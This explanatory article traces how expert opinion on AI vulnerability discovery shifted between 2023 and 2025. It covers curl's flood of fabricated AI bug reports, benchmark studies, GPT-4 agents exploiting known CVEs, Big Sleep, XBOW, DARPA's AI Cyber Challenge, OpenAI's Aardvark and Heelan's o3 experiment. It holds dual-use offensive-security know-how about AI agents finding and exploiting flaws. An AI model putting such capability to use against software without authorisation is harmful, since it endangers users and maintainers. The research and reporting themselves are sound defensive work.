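# How expert opinion on AI vulnerability discovery shifted from 2023 to 2025

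## Why experts distrusted AI vulnerability reports until mid-2025

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of artificial intelligence to find security flaws in software. In recent years it has mostly relied on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a program's security, for instance to read private data or take over a server, whereas an ordinary bug only makes the program misbehave. From 2023, people began sending software projects vulnerability reports written by chatbots. Most were wrong, and many maintainers and security researchers doubted that the models could find real flaws at all. Opinion shifted during 2025, as AI systems found real, previously unknown flaws and several prominent doubters changed their minds. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, a retrospective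 by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes the earlier mood as curiosity mixed with scepticism. Models at the time could explain a vulnerability or produce a plausible-looking exploit (code that uses a flaw), and they occasionally helped with code review.

### From suspicion to CVE

Someone suspects a flaw after noticing an odd line in the source code or crashing a program with strange input. They write this up and send it privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the project. A maintainer then triages the report by checking whether the flaw is real, whether it is new, and how much damage an attacker could do with it. If the report holds up, the maintainers write and release a fix. Many such flaws then receive an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) database, a public catalogue. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day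 Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes the database's purpose as keeping software up to date and letting researchers study known flaws. A CVE number shows that a flaw was accepted, but the flaw may not be serious. Some projects also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, often through a platform such as HackerOne.

Precision and recall measure how well a tool, or a crowd of reporters, finds vulnerabilities. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that are reported. If a program contains 10 vulnerabilities and a tool files 40 reports, 8 of which describe real ones, its precision is 8/40, or 20 percent, and its recall is 8/10, or 80 percent. The tool misses only two flaws, but the maintainer has to read and reject 32 false positives. Maintainers see precision every day in the reports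 they check, but they never see recall, because nobody knows how many flaws a live project still contains.

### curl and the cost of a plausible report

Daniel Stenberg created curl, a program and code library for moving data over the internet, and still leads its development. He estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026). In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (January 2024), Stenberg wrote that curl had received 415 vulnerability reports since its bug bounty opened a few years earlier. His team had confirmed 64 of them, about 15 percent, as security problems. Another 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar, and the remaining 274 were neither. Because the bounty had run for years, the low rate of confirmed reports reflects the work of people more than chatbots. Some reporters searched the source code for suspicious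 patterns, or at best ran a basic scanner, and forwarded whatever turned up in the hope of a few dollars.

Stenberg wrote that rubbish reports had not bothered him much because they were easy to recognise and quick to close, a little like stupid spam. Under the heading "Better crap is worse", he complained that the new false reports looked competent and so took longer to reject. This extra time can matter more than the share of reports that are valid. In a hypothetical example, 274 bad reports take about 23 hours to reject at five minutes each, but roughly 1,100 hours at half a working day each, even if the share of valid reports stays the same. Because curl puts security reports ahead of other work, this leaves less time for bug fixes and new features.

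He gave two examples. In the autumn of 2023, he had announced that curl would soon publish the details of CVE-2023-38545, a high-severity flaw. The day before publication, a HackerOne user warned that the code changes were already on the internet, which would have given attackers a head start. The warning was false, and the report mixed up details from older flaws whose fixes were rightly public. The user volunteered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had found the issue, which made the report quick to close.

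On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory a program has set aside) in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections on the web. The reporter had a decent reputation score on the platform, wrote proper English and attached a proposed fix. After nineteen minutes, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had read the code three times and found no overflow. He asked where it was, received answers that did not fit the code, asked again, and closed the report that afternoon. He saw several signs that a model had written the replies but did not know for certain. The case is therefore stronger evidence that fluent false reports waste maintainers' time than that AI produced this one.

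By May 2025, reports also included fabricated evidence. One report about HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages, included a demonstration exploit, a description of the test environment and output from GDB, a debugger for inspecting running programs. According to Brockmeier, the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it. Debugger output normally helps distinguish a demonstrated flaw from a suspected one, but output pasted into a report can be made up, so it proves nothing until a maintainer repeats the run.

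On 6 May 2025 Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether AI had helped, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent "AI slop". The maintainers used this term for plausible AI-generated reports that were sent unchecked and described no real flaw. According to heise online's *cURL maintainer*, a report about a nonexistent function prompted the announcement. Stenberg ended it, in the text that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, by writing that the maintainers "still have not seen a single valid security report" made with AI help.

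That tally included only the AI-assisted reports that curl could recognise. A careful reporter who let a model suggest a flaw, confirmed it by hand and wrote it up alone would have looked like any other expert. The new question did not fix this, because reporters admitted using AI only three or four times and then stopped, Stenberg later said. But he could still see the effect on reports as a whole. At the beginning of February 2026, just after curl had ended its bounty, he estimated that the share of valid reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

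In the January 2024 post, he granted that people might come to use AI productively to find and report security problems, and wrote that he was "convinced" that tools which worked at least part of the time would appear. He wanted a person to check each report before it was sent. By October 2025, he was praising the results of such tools.

### Tests on code with known answers

An inbox cannot separate a weak model from a careless sender. Researchers could, by giving the models code whose flaws they already knew.

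In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, on 228 code samples. They wrote 48 of the samples by hand, took 30 from real projects and made 150 by altering existing examples. The hand-written and real samples came in pairs, one vulnerable and one repaired, so a model that flagged every sample as vulnerable would get only half of them right. The team also tried 17 ways of prompting the models.

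In one exercise, Ullah and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a function could write past the memory it had reserved. The function replaces special characters in a text with longer codes. It accepts texts of up to 31 characters and reserves 129 bytes, four for each of 32 characters plus one. But an ampersand becomes a five-character code, so a text of 31 ampersands needs 155 bytes plus an end marker, and the function writes past its memory. When asked plainly, GPT-4 was wrong in all ten runs. It was right in eight of ten runs when the prompt cast it as a helpful assistant, and in two of ten when the prompt cast it as a security expert. All these runs used the setting meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible.

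GPT-4 did much better with worked examples and step-by-step instructions, getting 43 of the 48 hand-written cases right, but Ullah and colleagues still did not trust it. Most of the models tended to label repaired code vulnerable, and some correct verdicts came with an incorrect explanation. Small edits, sometimes just extra blank spaces, could change an answer, and renaming an unsafe function "non_vulnerable" made a model more likely to pass it. The models flagged the C function strcat, which joins two pieces of text, even where the code used it safely, and missed unsafe uses of strncat, its variant with a length limit. Such changes led to wrong answers in 17 percent of cases for GPT-4 and 26 percent for PaLM 2. The real cases covered 15 CVEs from 2023, later than the models' training data. Every model got several of them wrong, and worked examples no longer helped.

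A model that reacts to names can still score well on a poorly built test, and Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that most of the tests in use were poorly built. Test builders usually labelled every function changed in a vulnerability fix as vulnerable, although programmers often adjust harmless neighbouring code in the same fix. In BigVul, a popular collection, only a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were. In another collection, 18.9 percent of the vulnerable functions in the test set had exact copies in the training data, so a model could answer from memory.

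Ding and colleagues built a replacement, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They labelled more strictly, removed the copies, and trained on older code while testing on newer. The effect on scores was drastic. StarCoder2, an openly available model that the team had trained on BigVul, reached an F1 score of 68.26 percent on BigVul and 3.09 percent on PrimeVul. Retraining on PrimeVul raised this only to 18.05. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The imaginary tool with 20 percent precision and 80 percent recall would get 32 percent.)

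Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides the failure. PrimeVul's test set holds 695 vulnerable and 25,216 harmless functions, so a program that always answers "harmless" scores 97.3 percent, while the retrained StarCoder2 scored 97.0 percent. Ding and colleagues proposed a measure closer to a maintainer's concerns, the share of vulnerabilities a program misses when it is allowed false alarms on at most 0.5 percent of the harmless functions. Under that limit StarCoder2 missed almost 90 percent of the vulnerabilities, which means it would find about 72 of the 695 and could raise as many as 126 false alarms.

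To save money, the team tested GPT-4 only on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, that shared at least 80 percent of their text. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 labelled both functions correctly in 12.94 percent of pairs, compared with 22.70 percent for random guessing. It scored below chance because it gave both functions the same label, usually "vulnerable", in nearly four-fifths of pairs, which always counted as wrong. When it gave them different labels, it was right about three times in five. Its answers therefore carried some signal, but far too little to be useful in triage.

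Ding and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to tests of this kind, which is that a function's safety often depends on code elsewhere, such as whether its caller has already checked the input. A model that sees only the function may face a question that a human could not answer either. Ullah and colleagues supplied more of the surrounding code for the real CVEs, but they too had to cut the files to fit the models' input limits. The models in both studies were unable to run the program or test a suspicion. The results are about models from 2023 and early 2024 answering from text alone.

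### The dispute over GPT-4 and published flaws

Fang and colleagues used 91 lines of code to turn GPT-4 into an agent, a language model that works in steps with tools. They gave it a browser, web search, a terminal, a file editor and a code interpreter. They tested it in isolated copies of software with 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some systems have yet to patch. Given the CVE descriptions, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40 percent of the time. Nine other models exploited none of the flaws. Two open-source scanners also found none, though several of the flaws were outside what those scanners can examine. The team estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80, compared with roughly $25 for a human expert, and suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability".

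Chris Rohlf, a security specialist, had already disputed the group's previous paper in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). On 21 April he replied again in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), reporting that he had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and all were linked from the official database entries. Because the agent had web search, Rohlf thought GPT-4 had probably looked up the answers and combined existing pieces, which he considered useful automation but not a new hacking ability. When he gave GPT-4 a CVE description without search, it failed because it lacked a detail that the public exploits supply. Outsiders could not settle the matter because Fang and colleagues had released no code and had withheld their prompt at OpenAI's request.

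Rohlf was right that the 87 percent does not measure independent exploit writing. The paper includes no run with web search switched off, which would have been the obvious control. In a run without the CVE description, success fell to 7 percent, or one flaw of the 15. That result does not show whether the agent had been writing exploits or copying them, because without the description it had neither an explanation of the flaw nor anything to search for. The agent did succeed on 13 flaws, and Rohlf found public exploits for only 11, so in at least two cases he had found nothing ready to copy, although the agent may have read other write-ups. Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, whom Gregory (2024) interviewed for IBM, was also doubtful and preferred to call language models a "co-pilot for hacking" that needs human instruction. Later models have made these doubts about exploitation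 outdated. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview, working autonomously from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, had built eight working exploits.

Fang and Rohlf disagreed less about discovery, the ability that matters to someone reading bug reports, than their titles suggest. Rohlf saw "little evidence" that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, because their agent's success rate was only 7 percent without a description of the flaw. In those tests, the agent identified the right flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one of the flaws it identified. It typically chose one kind of attack and tried variations of it without going back to test another. Fang and colleagues thought helper agents might fix this. A later paper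 from the same group, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), reports that teams of agents can exploit real flaws that nobody has described to them.

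## The evidence that AI systems find real vulnerabilities: Big Sleep, XBOW, the AI Cyber Challenge and Aardvark

Ullah, Ding and their colleagues tested how well models could judge code by reading it. The systems that began to change opinion in late 2024 could also run a program, see whether it failed, and try again. Maintainers can use a failure they can reproduce without having to trust the model. Google, the start-up XBOW, the contestants in a US government competition and OpenAI all built agents that worked this way. But they gave their agents very different amounts of help and counted different things in their headline results.

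### Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Google Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In the autumn of 2024 the team tried its agent on SQLite, a widely used database engine. The agent ran on the Gemini 1.5 Pro model and had a code browser and a debugger. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and asked the agent to look for related problems that each change might have left unfixed. Researchers call this variant analysis. It suits language models because it narrows the question to whether a mistake programmers have already made has a similar one nearby.

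SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses −1 to mark a row's own identifier. One function treated the −1 as an ordinary column number and wrote to memory just before the start of a small array, an error that an attacker could probably exploit. The agent started from a large change only loosely connected to this function. Its first test failed because the team's copy of SQLite lacked an extension, so it looked for a built-in feature to use instead, which led it to the faulty code. The agent was vague about what was wrong until the program crashed, but then explained the cause correctly. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

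Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. But it was a single success, and the team did not publish how many of the other changes produced no finding. The team also compared the agent with fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. A standard fuzzer missed the flaw in 150 processor-hours, but that fuzzer is poorly suited to database queries because SQLite rejects most random text before it reaches the deeper code. The public fuzzing set-ups for SQLite had missed the flaw because one left out the affected feature and another contained an older version of the function. The team thought a fuzzer written specially for the target would probably have been at least as effective as the agent.

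In July 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced Big Sleep's second SQLite find, CVE-2025-6965, in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025). He described it as a critical flaw that only attackers had known about. Google's threat intelligence staff, who track attackers, had supplied the starting point, and Walker said their work and the agent's had together stopped an attack before it happened. If so, this find mattered more to users than the 2024 one, which was a flaw that never shipped. It is weaker evidence of what the agent can do alone, because Walker did not explain how specific the tip was, how the agent searched or what people contributed. The claim about the foiled attack rests on Google's account, though the CVE entry confirms the flaw. Big Sleep later found a flaw in curl.

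### XBOW's 1,060 reports

XBOW's agent attacks running web applications without seeing their source code. In June 2025 it reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the agent as needing no human input, but staff helped to compile the permitted targets from each bug bounty's rules and built a scoring system to pick the most promising ones. The agent then searched by itself, and automatic checks tested what it found. XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The results therefore reflect human selection and review as well as the agent's ability.

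XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes it published add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner dealt with the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner acknowledged the flaw, mostly without going on to resolve it |
| New or pending | 158 | The owner had not yet decided |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported the issue |
| Informative | 209 | The owner saw no need to act, in many cases because the programme's rules excluded that kind of flaw |
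| Not applicable | 36 | Mostly reports that XBOW's own team closed |

Owners had accepted 433 of the 1,060 reports, or 41 percent. Without the 158 undecided reports, the share is 433 of 886, or 49 percent. A duplicate usually describes a real flaw, so someone assessing only whether the agent can recognise flaws might count duplicates too, which raises the share to 72 percent. For owners, 49 percent is the fairer number because they learn nothing from a duplicate. None of these percentages matches XBOW's statement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". But even 41 percent is well above the 15 percent of reports that curl had confirmed as security problems by January 2024, although curl's maintainers were judging a different kind of software and no XBOW employee screened the reports they received.

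XBOW's severity figures seem to include many reports that were duplicates, undecided or rejected. XBOW counted 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity reports over 90 days. The total of 885 is about twice the number that owners had accepted.

First place in the ranking reflects reputation points, which a hunter can earn by finding many modest flaws or a few severe ones. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that XBOW belonged with the high-volume hunters. HackerOne scores each flaw from 1 to 50 for severity and reach, and XBOW scored around 17. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, denied that it found only shallow flaws, and the agent had discovered an unknown vulnerability in a Palo Alto Networks VPN product that affected more than 2,000 hosts. De Moor also said the bounties had brought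 in less than the agent cost to run. After complaints about a venture-funded company competing with individuals, HackerOne began ranking companies separately.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which began with 42 teams. Seven reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention on challenges built from real open-source projects in C and Java, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, most of them modelled on old vulnerabilities but written afresh so that a language model could not recall them from its training data.

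For each of the 48 scored challenges, the organisers gave the systems harnesses, which are small programs that feed inputs into the code under test. For 32 of the challenges, they also supplied a code change to examine. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail repeatably, and it earned more points if it also repaired the flaw.

Most teams combined language models with fuzzing. The models wrote scripts to generate promising inputs for the fuzzer, or found suspicious code and tried to write an input that would make it fail. Theori, which came third, relied mostly on models. Theori's Tyler Nighswander said the system would still work without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The article presented the winning teams' leaders as sceptics who had become believers.

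The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it, so older accounts put the share found at 77 percent. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37 percent) and patched 15. The gain is large, but the two rounds used different flaws, and the finalists could run their systems on their own cloud servers instead of in a tightly restricted environment. The 54 also combines the results of all seven systems, while the security company Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, counted 28 vulnerabilities for its system, Buttercup.

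To test how many of the 54 flaws needed AI, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran ordinary fuzzing on the same challenges. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning Team Atlanta. They favoured the fuzzer by running it only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and they gave each harness 16 processor cores and three runs of up to six hours. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

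The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed. Some of these require an input that random changes rarely produce, such as a valid PDF file containing a certain kind of form, or text that still triggers the flaw after the program has decoded it. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models, with good reason, since one team, Fuzzing Brain, added only language models to plain parallel fuzzing and still found several of the 22. But 15 of the 22 were in challenges where the systems had received a code change to examine, much as Big Sleep had with SQLite. The contest therefore supports the claim that language models can find flaws that fuzzing misses, especially when they are given a specific part of the code to examine.

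The AI Cyber Challenge is weaker evidence that these systems are reliable. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the final. Another team's system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it crashed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

Accuracy varied just as much. The share of correct submissions ranged from 43 to 95 percent, according to the scoreboard in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, presented by Andrew Carney, who ran the programme for DARPA. Theori, at 44 percent, lost about 16 points in penalties and missed second place by fewer than nine. Patches caused much of the inaccuracy. A repeatable crash proves that a flaw exists, but a patch can stop the crash without fixing the flaw. When Zhang and colleagues gave two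 simpler AI agents the failing inputs and asked for repairs, 38 percent of one agent's patches and 46 percent of the other's passed every automatic test but were found to be wrong when people read them.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, of which DARPA announced 18. Zhang and colleagues, using the contest's database, counted 25 in ten projects. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports 27 issues, all of which specialists reproduced before telling the projects about them. Not all of these counted as vulnerabilities, because some projects had already fixed the code and others did not regard the behaviour as a security problem. Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect errors of any type when they process a file, so an error caused by a file is documented behaviour.

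### What a flaw cost in the contest

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because a bounty pays for one new vulnerability, while the $152 is defined in Carney's slides as the cost of a "task success". A success could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on an alert from a static analysis tool (one that searches source code without running it), or a bundle linking such results. One flaw could therefore produce several successes for each of seven teams.

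A better estimate starts from the total. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models. They found 54 planted and, by DARPA's count, 18 real flaws, which makes 72:

$359,000 / 72 ≈ $5,000 per distinct flaw

Using Zhang and colleagues' figure of 25 real flaws, the result is about $4,500. At $152 each, the same $359,000 would have bought roughly 2,360 successes. Even if all seven teams had scored in all four ways on each of the 72 flaws, they would have had only 2,016 successes. If DARPA simply divided total spending by successes, it must have counted repeated results for the same flaw.

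The $5,000 figure overstates the cost of running one system, because seven teams paid to search the same code. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and found 28 vulnerabilities, or about $1,400 each, including patches. But both figures leave out the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist had received $2 million, and the work of the people who prepared the harnesses.

Planted flaws can only stand in for natural ones, so what the systems did after the contest matters more. DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software, with at most $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time this follow-up ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000. People were involved again at this stage, with DARPA reviewing the teams' proposals and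 following how they dealt with maintainers. Woeste writes that one system, Fuzzing Brain, reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36.

### Aardvark, Codex Security and the missing precision figure

OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent running on GPT-5, on 30 October 2025 as a private test for selected partners. Like Big Sleep in 2024, it examines code changes, but it does so continuously and for whole organisations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first reads a project's code and writes a threat model, an account of what the software has to protect and from whom. It then checks each new change against that model and searches the project's history for older flaws. When it suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy of the software. It also proposes a patch, which a person reviews. It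 does not use fuzzing.

OpenAI reported that Aardvark had a recall of 92 percent, meaning it found 92 percent of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of prepared code repositories. OpenAI did not publish how many vulnerabilities the test contained or Aardvark's precision, the share of its reports that were correct. High recall alone does not show that a tool is useful, because a tool that flagged every line of code would reach 100 percent.

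OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 percent of code changes introduce bugs. When bugs are that rare, the share of a tool's reports that are right depends heavily on its false-alarm rate, which is the missing number. Suppose a tool with 92 percent recall checks 1,000 changes, of which 12 are faulty. It catches 11. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 988 sound changes, it raises 20 false alarms, and only about 35 percent of its reports are right. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent, it raises one false alarm, and more than 90 percent of its reports are right. Vulnerabilities are rarer than bugs in general, so a tool that looks only for vulnerabilities needs an even lower false-alarm rate to be right as often.

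The ten CVEs that OpenAI reported from open-source projects are firmer evidence, because they are previously unknown flaws in real software. They show that Aardvark can find such flaws, but not how many false positives people had to discard.

In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and opened it to more customers. By then its findings had received 14 CVEs. Over 30 days it had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. OpenAI cited the presence of critical findings in fewer than 0.1 percent of changes as a sign that the tool made little noise, but that figure doesn't show how many findings were correct. OpenAI also wrote that the false positive rate had fallen by more than half during the trial, without giving a starting rate. The rate could have fallen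 from 80 to 35 percent or from 10 to 4 percent, a difference that would matter to a maintainer.

By June the numbers were much bigger. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports more than 30 million scanned changes in over 30,000 code bases, with 70,000 findings that people had marked as fixed and 500,000 that software had judged fixed. The 70,000 are better evidence because a person at least looked at those findings, but *Daybreak* still gives no precision figure.

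That month the company also started a programme with Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that frontier models "produce a high volume of false positives", so engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they worked on 19 projects, opened 51 public issues and proposed 64 code changes, 37 of which maintainers had already accepted. Many of those changes added tests or features instead of fixing vulnerabilities. A later running count by Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 code bases and 466 merged fixes. The ratio of merged fixes to potential bugs doesn't measure precision, because many fixes were still pending and the bug total includes reports that reviewers had closed.

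Outsiders could not easily fill the gap. In late July 2026 OpenAI published the code of Codex Security's command-line tool, but only approved customers could use the scanner behind it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*).

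## Which sceptics changed their view, and how far

OpenAI never published Aardvark's precision, but a few researchers and maintainers could check AI findings themselves against code they knew well. Several of them were doubtful or disappointed at first but changed their minds at different times between 2024 and 2026, though most kept some of their doubt.

### Sean Heelan's experiment with o3

In May 2025, the month Stenberg threatened to ban people who sent AI slop, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan published a test of OpenAI's o3 model. Heelan builds tools on language models, so he was more a disappointed user than an opponent. He wrote that there had been hints of promise since GPT-4, but that results on real problems had "never quite lived up to the hope or the hype".

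*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes Heelan's work on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found one flaw there by hand, CVE-2025-37778. It is a use-after-free, meaning that the program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it, although an attacker may have since filled it with something else. When a client with a valid session logs in again through Kerberos, ksmbd frees its record of the user. The programmers seem to have assumed that later code would either replace the record or not use it, but an attacker can prevent the replacement and then reach code that still uses the freed record.

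Heelan tested whether o3 could find this flaw just by reading the code, with no tools and no way to run the program. He gave it about 3,300 lines, covering the part that handles logins, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that opens and closes connections. He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, explained what ksmbd does and who might attack it, and urged it to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. Because the model's answers vary, he sent the same request 100 times.

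o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and saw no flaw in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. These figures add up to 102. He does not explain the difference, though a run may have produced more than one report. Taken as they stand, they give:

precision = 8 / (8 + 28) ≈ 22 percent

A maintainer would not welcome reports of that quality, but the result looks better for a researcher who can repeat the request cheaply. If the runs are independent, 28 of them give a 90 percent chance of at least one correct report (1 − 0.92²⁸ ≈ 0.90). The researcher would have about ten reports to read, two of them correct.

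Heelan next gave o3 the code for every command that ksmbd accepts, about 12,000 lines, and ran the request another 100 times. The model found the known flaw only once. But among the other reports, Heelan found a flaw he had not known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. It occurs when two connections share a session and one logs off. The kernel then releases the user record while the other connection may still be using it. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

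The report also revealed a mistake in his own fix for the Kerberos flaw. He had proposed releasing the record and immediately erasing the reference to it, but a second connection could still use the record between those two steps. Some of o3's earlier reports had described this problem.

Heelan wrote of reading the new report: "I felt my expectations shift". He now thought that vulnerability researchers should use such models in their work, at least for problems that fit into 10,000 lines of code. He did not think the models were about to replace experts, and he warned that they still produced nonsense.

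A reader called Ryan objected in the comments that language models understand nothing, and that a new flaw so similar to the one in the test was no surprise. The similarity does limit the result. Both flaws release the same record too early, and Heelan had picked the component and asked for that type of flaw. Heelan replied that he did not care whether the model "understood" code. He compared it to a fuzzer, whose output can be 99 percent useless as long as something filters it, but in this experiment Heelan did the filtering himself.

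### The contest teams

Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who led Team Atlanta, changed his mind more completely. "As hackers we started this competition as AI skeptics", he told Georgia Tech (2025) after his team had won the AI Cyber Challenge and its $4 million first prize. On *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, he said they had tried every available language model service on the team's own benchmark at the start of the contest and judged them all unusable. The team decided not to use them and to show what traditional techniques could do.

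Part of that benchmark replaced the names in code with meaningless words. The early models then could not work out what the code did, a weakness that Ullah and colleagues had also exposed in 2023 by renaming functions. Around the semifinal, in August 2024, newer models could, even with code that the team had written for the test and no model could have seen in training. Kim gave no scores, but his account is useful evidence because a sceptical team repeated its own test and got a different result.

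The team then used language models throughout its system, for instance in symbolic execution, a technique that calculates which inputs would make a program take a particular path. Symbolic execution fails at hash functions, which scramble data in a practically irreversible way. A language model can recognise such a function and suggest replacing it, for the analysis only, with one that returns its input unchanged, so that the calculation can continue.

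Kim still complained that the models were slow and expensive. Team Atlanta wrote after the final that AI alone was not enough and that traditional program analysis remained essential. The team had also refused to submit any patch without an input that proved the flaw existed.

Kim has a commercial interest in the subject. He was a vice president at Samsung Research during the contest, and he and several teammates later joined Microsoft to build MDASH, its system for finding vulnerabilities. Even so, in Microsoft's *From research to reality* he named types of flaw that AI handles badly: side channels, where a program leaks secrets through its timing or similar behaviour, and code that departs from a formal specification.

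Michael Brown, who led the design of Trail of Bits' Buttercup, had expected the contest to rely too heavily on AI and to "fall on its face". He told OpenSSF that he "had to convert" himself. His team used language models to write starting inputs for a fuzzer and to write patches. Both worked better than he expected, especially the patching. He pointed out that the contest's open-source projects were probably in the models' training data, which made patching easier.

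Brown changed his view less than Kim did. He still held that language models suit small, well-defined tasks and are poor at producing an input that makes a program crash. The experience of another finalist, Fuzzing Brain, counts against the last point. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams, reports that Fuzzing Brain produced about 90 percent of its proofs by having thousands of AI agents reason about the code, and fell back on fuzzing when they failed. Trail of Bits, Brown's employer, sells security engineering and later worked with OpenAI, so it gains from interest in such tools.

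DARPA's Andrew Carney told OpenSSF that some finalists remained sceptical even while competing. He added that leading experts outside the contest changed their view "pretty drastically" after Team Atlanta's system found a real flaw in SQLite in 2024. He didn't name those experts, and he had a programme to defend, so his remark is weak evidence about outside opinion.

### Daniel Stenberg and the new analysers

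Stenberg's evidence came from reports sent to curl, not from a test of his own. On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a flaw that was later assigned CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg called it the first report to curl in which someone seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem correctly. He could not tell how much of the work people had done, and he said the exchange had "felt very human".

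In mid-September Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher, reported a flaw in curl's code for Kerberos logins over the file transfer protocol FTP. The flaw was real, but a second bug stopped the code from working at all, so no attacker could reach it. The maintainers removed the feature. Rogers had nearly kept quiet, and he told Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?* that he could see the bugs in the code but feared ending up in Stenberg's "hall of shame". When Stenberg learned how Rogers worked, he asked for the full, unreviewed list of findings.

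That list held more than 200 suspected problems, most of them found with ZeroPath, a commercial AI analyser. Stenberg's first reaction, which Willison reproduced in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, was to call them "truly awesome findings", mostly small bugs with perhaps one or two security flaws. On 23 September Stanislav Fort of the start-up Aisle reported another vulnerability, which curl confirmed. Rogers then sent two more lists, with 47 and 158 items, and Fort sent about 20. By 10 October the total had passed 400.

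The first list led to about 50 fixes, a rate of roughly 25 percent. Nearly all the fixes were for ordinary bugs and none was critical, so this rate does not measure the tool's precision at finding vulnerabilities. It also understates how often the tool was right, since the maintainers left many real but trivial problems alone. Stenberg wrote that remarkably few items were complete false positives. Nobody had screened the list, so the 25 percent rate reflects the tool's raw output more closely than XBOW's results do.

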